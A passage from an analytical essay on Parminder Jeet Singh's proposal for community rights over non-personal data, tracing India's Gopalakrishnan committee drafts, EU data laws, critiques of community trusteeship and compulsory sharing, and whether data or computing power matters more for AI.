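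One of Singh's examples of the kind of integration he wanted to prevent was OpenAI, which had accepted a billion dollars from Microsoft, partly as cloud services. It is less clear how his proposal would apply to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released two years later. He would bar AI developers from consumer services in sectors such as health and transport, but a general chatbot gives medical advice and plans journeys without belonging to either sector.

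### The Gopalakrishnan committee

The ministry set up the committee in September 2019 under Kris Gopalakrishnan, a co-founder of the software company Infosys. Its eight members included civil servants, a computer scientist, the president of the industry association NASSCOM, and Singh. Singh was therefore advising the government on the same subject when he published his outline law.

The committee released a draft in July 2020 that was close to the outline. It divided non-personal data into public, community and private data, gave communities trustees, and treated companies as custodians. It would let businesses request data for economic purposes, including competition. The terms of access were also similar. Raw community data would be free, and companies could charge more as they added more value.

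Singh defended the July draft in an essay in The Hindu, also published by IT for Change as *Treating Data as Commons*. He compares data to roads and electricity, which governments either owned or regulated closely so that every business could use them. He argues that if all companies had the data, they would have to compete on the quality of their services. He thought India could gain a "formidable first mover advantage" by legislating early. He refers to the committee in the third person, and nothing in the copy on IT for Change's website identifies him as a member.

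After receiving more than 1,500 comments, the committee published a revised draft in December 2020. It dropped the three classes of data, and with them the term "community data", but still held that a community can exercise rights over non-personal data. More importantly, the committee no longer recommended compulsory sharing between companies for business purposes, reasoning that companies already share data with each other. It kept only sharing for the public good, through High Value Datasets.

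To create such a dataset, a government body or non-profit organisation would apply to a new Non-Personal Data Authority. The applicant would have to show that the dataset served the public, that enough community organisations were interested, and that it had the skills to run the dataset. It could then request data from all the major custodians, and the Authority would step in only if one refused. Companies would have to supply aggregates and selected fields of raw data, but never a complete raw dataset or anything they had inferred from it. They could recover the cost of anonymising and transferring the data, but not of collecting it.

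This scheme is narrower than Singh's but keeps part of his industrial aim. The committee counted helping start-ups as one of the public benefits of a High Value Dataset, so a competitor could still obtain the data once a trustee had assembled it.

Some of the committee's choices weakened the communities themselves. It listed five principles from the law on natural resources and traditional knowledge, including a community's prior informed consent. But MeitY leaves out consent when it explains how the principles shaped the recommendations. Singh and Gurumurthy guessed that the committee did not want to suggest that companies needed permission to collect data. Individuals would get only a notice and a chance to opt out of having their data anonymised.

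Some of the examples of trustees are roughly what Singh had in mind. A citizens' group would look after data on waste in its own part of Bangalore, and a farmers' organisation would look after local soil data. But in another example, the trustee for a register of the skills of India's IT workers would be NASSCOM, which represents technology companies, so the employers' association would exercise the workers' rights.

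In their 2021 draft, Singh and Gurumurthy praised the revised scheme but regretted that the committee had not addressed the data rights of small businesses that depend on platforms. This was a serious gap because much of Singh's case rests on restaurants and traders.

### What India did instead

The committee strongly recommended a new national law, but the government never introduced one. In May 2022 the ministry instead published a draft National Data Governance Framework Policy. Government departments would contribute anonymised data to a common platform under a new India Data Management Office, and researchers and start-ups could apply to use it. The policy would encourage private companies to take part but not require them to.

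Clause 91 of the Personal Data Protection Bill of 2019 offered another route to compulsory sharing. It would have let the central government order companies to hand over anonymised and other non-personal data for planning and public services. The committee had asked for the clause to be removed so that its own proposed law could cover the subject, but that law was never passed. The government withdrew the whole bill in August 2022, and the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, which Parliament passed a year later, covers only personal data. The Act also omits the 2019 bill's right to move one's data to another provider, which Singh and Gurumurthy regarded as almost the only economic right that privacy laws offered.

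The ministry issued the rules under the Act in November 2025, and most of the duties on companies begin in May 2027. The rules cover areas such as notices, consent, security and breaches. They let the government demand information from companies for certain state purposes, including national security, but give communities no rights.

In March 2025 the government also opened AIKosh, a platform that offers datasets and models to AI developers. Like the data infrastructure Singh wanted, it gives Indian start-ups a shared place to find data. However, companies choose whether to contribute, so the platform cannot make them share the data that gives them their advantage.

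No private company had to share data under the committee's framework, because the Authority, the trustees and the High Value Datasets never existed in law. India therefore provides no evidence of whether community rights would work in practice.

### The European comparison

The European Union did pass laws that compel companies to share data. When Singh and Gurumurthy wrote in January 2021, these laws were still drafts or plans, and the two hoped the promised Data Act would state collective rights explicitly.

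The Data Governance Act, which has applied since September 2023, recognises data cooperatives and requires data intermediaries to be neutral. But it gives cooperatives no collective rights, an omission Singh and Gurumurthy had criticised in the draft.

The Digital Markets Act is more useful to cooperatives. It keeps the right of access that the draft gave to businesses, and requires the largest platform companies, or "gatekeepers", to provide the data free and continuously. Gatekeepers may not use businesses' non-public data to compete with those businesses. A business can authorise somebody else to obtain its data, so traders on Amazon could appoint a cooperative to obtain data for all of them. Each trader would still hold the right separately, and the cooperative would have only the rights its members delegated to it.

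Uber's drivers cannot do the same, because Uber is not a gatekeeper under the Digital Markets Act. It may be difficult to make it one, because the Act covers online intermediaries. In December 2017 the EU's Court of Justice agreed with Advocate General Szpunar, whose opinion Singh had cited with approval, that Uber provides a transport service and not merely an online one. The ruling recognised Uber's control over its drivers, but it may also keep them from using the Act.

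Google must also offer rival search engines anonymised search data on FRAND terms. An American court has imposed a similar duty. Massarotto reports in *Forget Breaking Up Google—Regulate Its Data Monopoly* that Judge Amit Mehta ordered Google to share part of its data because it had amassed an unparalleled quantity through anticompetitive agreements. The order came in September 2025, almost five years after the US government sued, which supports Singh and Gurumurthy's complaint that competition law acts too late. Both measures benefit Google's competitors but give no rights to the people whose searches produced the data.

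The Data Act has applied since September 2025 and mainly concerns connected products such as cars, tractors and factory machines. Users can obtain the data these products generate and pass it to another company, though not to a gatekeeper. Public authorities can demand data from companies in cases of exceptional need. Cloud providers must also make it easier for customers to leave, a modest step towards the cloud neutrality Singh wanted. But the rights to product data belong to individual users, so the farmers of a district have no claim as a group to the pattern across all their fields, even though each can get the data from their own tractor. A taxi driver can ask the maker of a connected car for the car's data, but the Act gives the driver no right to Uber's trip records.

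In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to simplify these laws in a package called the Digital Omnibus. It would merge the Data Governance Act into the Data Act and make registration voluntary for data intermediaries. Public authorities could demand companies' data only in public emergencies, and manufacturers would have more grounds for withholding trade secrets. A company could also run an intermediary without setting up a separate legal entity, as long as it kept the work functionally separate. Singh and Gurumurthy had instead wanted a law that would stop companies such as Google and Facebook from collecting people's data directly and make them go through independent intermediaries.

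## The main disputes over community data

### Who is the community, and who speaks for it?

Singh's proposal gives rights to "the community", so somebody has to decide who belongs to it. The first draft of the Indian committee's report counted as a community any group with common interests whose members deal with each other socially or economically, even if they only meet online. The Internet Democracy Project, an Indian research organisation, objected in its September 2020 submission to the committee, *Reclaiming the person in non-personal data*. Kovacs and Jain, who wrote the submission, called the definition both too broad and too specific.

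Some critics think the concept of community data is too broad because it puts every group on an equal footing. They see it as a useful political tool for marginalised peoples, such as the Māori in New Zealand, who want a say over what data anyone collects about them. They argue that it no longer serves this purpose if the users of a shopping app can claim the same status.

Kovacs and Jain also thought it too specific, because it assumed that groups have stable members, whereas data analysis often creates new groups. Suppose a lender's model finds that people who top up their phones in small amounts late at night tend to accept high interest rates. These people have never met, and none of them knows that the group exists, so no trustee could speak for them. Kovacs and Jain would protect them by other means, such as audits of automated decisions and a duty on companies to justify them. Their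 objection is a serious problem for Singh because he wants community rights to stop companies from using intelligence against a group, but a model can pick out a group that has no institutions to hold those rights.

Communities also overlap. The Internet Governance Project, at Georgia Tech in the United States, gave the example of an Indian airline that buys an engine from an American manufacturer, which receives the engine's operating data. The manufacturer, the airline, either company's home country and the people in the places the airline serves might all claim to own the data. Singh's rule handles this case fairly well. The data describes the airline's engine, so the airline would hold the primary rights and the manufacturer would be a custodian. The rule is less helpful for Bangalore's ride data, which describes both drivers and residents, or for data that a neighbourhood, a city and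 a state could each claim.

Even a community with clear boundaries needs somebody to act for it, and the committee expected this to be a government body in many cases. Kovacs and Jain thought that would shift power from marginalised groups to the state. They wanted members to choose and run the trustee, and pointed to India's village councils, which they credited with giving women and disadvantaged castes and tribes a much stronger voice over three decades. The Internet Governance Project found nothing in the committee's scheme that would let a community check whether its trustee was acting in its interest. People who were harmed would have to know about the harm and complain through a registered non-profit, which costs money. The Wire added that the committee had not dealt with trustees' conflicts of interest.

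In *Through thick and thin*, Fia and van Maanen (2025) offer a way to judge where community rights might work. They borrow seven measures of community from Taylor Dotson, such as how closely members are tied to each other and how they settle disputes. Members of a "thick" community, such as the Māori, share an identity and cannot easily leave. A "thin" community might be a group of companies that pool data under a contract they can leave.

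Fia and van Maanen warn against "community-washing", in which policymakers describe a thin group as if it were thick. Their example is Sidewalk Toronto, a planned "smart" district whose data scheme failed. They blame the failure on the assumption that the city's different communities had the same interests and needs. Minorities inside a group may suffer most, because rules written for a united community can obscure their different effects on its members.

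Most of Singh's precedents involve close-knit communities, such as forest villages and families of traditional healers, which had shared livelihoods before any statute recognised them. The residents of Bangalore have weaker ties, such as shared roads and perhaps a delivery app. This does not rule out his proposal. Fia and van Maanen recount a debate in which Sara Singleton and Michael Taylor argued that a commons succeeds largely because its users already form a community. Ostrom agreed that community mattered, but replied that a government can bring users together first and shared beliefs can develop later. On her view, India could start with trustees and a legal framework, but the arrangement would probably not last unless a real community formed around it.

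Singh and Gurumurthy reply that the law only needs a workable way to identify a community. People use most digital services in a particular place, so a city's residents can be the community for its ride-hailing data, a region's farmers for their farm data, and a parent-teacher association for data from educational services. Where the facts don't settle who the community is, they would rely on their legal fiction. The regulator who decides whether a group counts as a community would also judge whether its trustee is suitable, whether enough members take part, and whether someone complaining of harm is entitled to do so. They would accept the fiction if it produced a good system of data sharing.

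Recognising a data community in law relies on a legal fiction, much as treating a company as a person does. But a company has a register of shareholders and voting rules, so it is clear how it reaches a decision. A legal fiction can define who belongs to a data community and still leave it unclear what the community wants.

To restrain the state, Singh and Gurumurthy reject compulsory acquisition and rely on the public trust doctrine, as India's proposed water law did. They want the most local suitable body to run each dataset, so that hospitals and districts, for instance, would keep much of India's health data. The doctrine has had some force in India, where the Supreme Court used it in 1996 to cancel a motel's lease of riverside land in Himachal Pradesh. But misuse of data can be harder to detect than a motel on a riverbank, because a police force could search a city's travel records without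 the public finding out.

Singh's own draft law adds to the worry because it lets the closest unit of government act as trustee for a geographic community, through a "legitimately constituted body", but does not require residents to elect that body or let them dismiss it. In the endnote to their 2021 draft, Singh and Gurumurthy admit that trustees may abuse their power for selective benefits and that governments may gain too much control over data. They also admit that the Indian committee had not given adequate guidance on checks and balances.

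The best answer defenders of community data rights give their critics is that the companies now holding the data do not represent the community at all. Bar and Bench's *Exploring community data rights over non-personal data* similarly defends these rights as a matter of distributive justice, because Indian citizens and businesses generate Amazon's sales data but have no say in how Amazon uses it.

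Singh's colleagues Gurumurthy and Chami (2021) took a different approach. In *Governing the abstract object of data*, they argue that models based on natural resources do not apply to data, because data gives rise to many communities at once, which makes it hard to say whom to include and who should represent them. Gurumurthy had published the discussion draft with Singh five months earlier.

Their "semi-commons" gives rights to each kind of user, so nobody has to identify the community first. Cherian explains that individuals could obtain data about themselves, and other companies could obtain raw or aggregate data under conditions that fit the country's economic and social policy. Public agencies would have "authority access" if a specific law backed it. Gurumurthy and Chami's example is Barcelona, where residents can use cryptographic tools to contribute data, on their own terms, to a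 city data commons that local companies and cooperatives can access.

This avoids most of the objections about boundaries, but if nobody holds a right on behalf of a city's street vendors, nobody can refuse a lender who meets the conditions for access. Public agencies would also get data without going through a trustee. Gurumurthy and Chami leave derived data and intelligence for later work, although Singh thinks the platforms' power lies there.

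A trial could settle much of this. The Indian committee suggested starting with health data, but the suggestion was not carried out. A useful trial would give some districts an elected trustee and others a government one, and record how often each kind of trustee refused requests, including those from the state.

### Would compulsory sharing create competitors?

Companies pay to collect, clean and combine data because they expect to profit from it. The Internet Governance Project argues that they would do less of this if they had to share the results. A competitor could use a trustee to obtain their records, and companies might protect themselves by claiming that a dataset contained personal data or trade secrets.

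Singh and Gurumurthy reply that most of this data is a by-product. A ride-hailing company has to record where a trip starts and ends to charge for it, so it would keep doing so even if it had to share the record. Companies that make special investments could sell their data at a regulated price, as electricity generators do.

The by-product argument is convincing for the bare record of a trip but weaker for the quality of the data, because a company chooses how often to log a car's position and how long to keep the log. In Singh's own account of platforms, investors accept years of losses because they expect one winner to control the sector. They may be less willing to do so if the winner has to share its data. Singh might welcome the drop in investment, but there would then be fewer platforms producing data to share.

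Wider sharing also reduces privacy, even when companies remove the names. Kovacs and Jain cite a journalist and a data scientist who obtained the "anonymous" browsing histories of three million Germans and said that ten web addresses were enough to single a person out.

Singh and Gurumurthy also deny that community data is a trade secret. They noted in 2021 that India had no trade secrets statute. Common law protects secrets within a relationship, such as that between a company and its employee. They think this protection is no defence against a legal duty to share data. Under the World Trade Organization's intellectual property agreement, information is not a trade secret if it is "readily accessible" to people who normally deal with that kind of information. They take "readily accessible" information to include anything a rival could find out with enough effort, such as the speed of traffic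 on a public road.

This is hard to reconcile with the rest of their case. In their 2020 brief they argued that rivals cannot simply collect the same data without a platform of their own. If that is true, the data is hardly "readily accessible". Their comparison with a natural monopoly partly resolves the conflict, since a second electricity network is possible but wasteful. But "readily accessible" then has to include information that is very expensive to obtain, and a trade tribunal might well reject that reading.

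Economic theory supports part of Singh's position. *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (Jones and Tonetti, 2020) presents a mathematical model in which many companies can learn from the same data at once, and compares different ownership rules with the best outcome society could achieve. When companies own the data in the model, they share too little of it because they fear that new competitors will displace them, and they give consumers less privacy than consumers want. When consumers own the data, they keep some of it private and sell the rest to many companies, and the outcome is close to the best possible.

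The hoarding in the model matches Singh's description, but the remedy is individual ownership, which he rejects. Consumers in the model weigh their own privacy against their own gains, so it does not answer his objection that one person's sale of data can expose everyone like them. The model also cannot show whether sharing would discourage collection, because it treats data as a by-product of consumption, as Tonetti explains in a set of slides. Singh makes the same assumption. The Center for Growth and Opportunity, an American research centre, adds that the model does not hold if companies cannot learn from each other's data, for example if Tesla's systems could not use Uber's records.

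Open banking already enables data sharing on a large scale by letting bank customers pass their transaction data to other companies. In *Customer Data Access and Fintech Entry*, Tania Babina and colleagues (2025) counted 49 countries with open banking policies and found that adopting them led to more investment in new financial technology companies. In British data, they also found small businesses forming relationships with new lenders. In their model, however, customers who are costly to serve or who want to keep their data private may pay more for credit.

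This is good evidence that access to data can help newcomers. Banks need payment records to run their accounts, so sharing the records was unlikely to stop banks from collecting them, which fits the by-product argument. But each customer decides separately whether to share, and the newcomer gets that customer's history. Singh wants newcomers to get data showing patterns across a whole sector, whether or not each person in it agrees.

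Search engines are a less encouraging case. For *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2025), Allcott, Castillo and colleagues ran an experiment with American desktop users to find out why Google's market share is so large. Requiring people to choose a search engine made little difference. Paying Google users to try Microsoft's Bing had a larger effect, because many of them liked it better than they had expected. According to the team's article in ProMarket, 40 per cent of the users who had to use Bing for a limited time kept using it afterwards, though 44 per cent of those who stayed said they had forgotten to switch back.

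From these results, Allcott and colleagues estimated that Bing would gain 15 percentage points of market share if people judged its quality correctly and could switch without effort. In a 2026 revision, they estimated that removing such obstacles would double Bing's share. In the 2025 version, they also used Microsoft's search logs to estimate how much extra data improves results. They concluded that giving Google's search and click records to Microsoft might have only a limited effect on market shares.

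So habit and false beliefs seem to have held Bing back more than a lack of data. This also counts against Singh and Gurumurthy's claim that a single controller of data is "exponentially" more intelligent than several. But Microsoft already had data from an enormous number of searches, and a start-up with none might gain much more from Google's. The team also had to estimate the effect of sharing, since Google had not handed over the data.

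Judge Mehta has since ordered Google to share some of its data. The Justice Department had asked for ten years of data sharing, as Tech Brew (2025) reported, but the order is narrower. For six years, Google must give qualified competitors access to parts of its search index and to some records of how people use its results, but not to its advertising data. The order applies to one company because it broke competition law, whereas Singh would make every major data collector in a sector share, even if it had broken no law. The judge also banned exclusive deals to distribute Google's search engine, so if Google's rivals grow, it will be hard to tell how much the data helped.

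A regulator could learn more by making ride-hailing or delivery companies share their data in some cities before others. It could then compare how many competitors start up, how many survive, and how much data the established companies still record.

### Is data still the main source of power in AI?

In their 2020 brief, Singh and Gurumurthy argued that the big digital companies were giving away expensive AI engines to get more data. That may be true of AI services that run on the supplier's own computers. But a business can download an open model and run it on its own machines, in which case the developer never sees the data.

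Much of the evidence since then suggests that computing power is the scarcer resource. *Computational Power and AI* (2023), which Singh's co-author Vipra wrote with Sarah Myers West for the AI Now Institute, describes how a few companies dominate its supply, from chips to cloud services. Even if India passed Singh's data law, its start-ups might still have to rent computing power from Amazon or Microsoft. Singh also recognised this problem when he called for a public computing infrastructure.

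Chips matter to China's AI developers even when their access to data stays the same. Some have relied on Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, but American restrictions now threaten that access. The Business Times reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026), citing unnamed sources, that the developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses that access entirely. This is only a forecast, but the delay would come from losing chips, since Moonshot would have the same data as before.

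The Business Times described a second threat, an American crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Distillation gives a developer some of a model's intelligence without the data behind it. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek (2025) trained smaller models from Alibaba and Meta on about 800,000 examples prepared with its own large model, and they became much better at mathematics and programming. This weakens Singh's claim that whoever holds the data controls the intelligence. Distillation is less useful for local knowledge, because a chatbot's answers will not include data such as last night's taxi trips in Bangalore.

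Companies' spending is a rough guide to what they need. In June 2025 Meta agreed to invest about 14 billion dollars in Scale AI, which pays people to label and write training data, and hired Scale AI's chief executive to lead its AI work. Meta evidently wanted both data and talent, but it spent far more that year, roughly 70 billion dollars, on data centres and other capital projects. Scale AI's data also fits poorly into Singh's theory, because workers are paid to produce it and it does not come from the life of a community.

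AI developers pay for data that communities produce. Reuters reported in February 2024 that Google would pay the discussion site Reddit about 60 million dollars a year to train AI on its posts. The payment goes to Reddit, and the people who wrote the posts have no collective claim to it. Singh's complaint about who benefits from community data therefore still applies, even if data now matters less than chips.

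Singh's account of power has held up best for data from people using a product. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, reported in September 2025 that it was continually retraining the model behind its code suggestions on whether programmers accepted or rejected them. The new version made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28 per cent higher. This is the loop Singh described in 2017, in which using a service produces data that improves it.

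Access to chips and capital may therefore determine who can build a general AI model, while access to data still determines who can use one to run a particular sector. Food delivery would be a good test. Singh would be right about that sector if a well-funded newcomer with an excellent general model had to buy delivery records, or spend years delivering meals, before it could predict a neighbourhood's orders as well as Zomato can. He would be wrong if the newcomer could match Zomato's predictions without those records.
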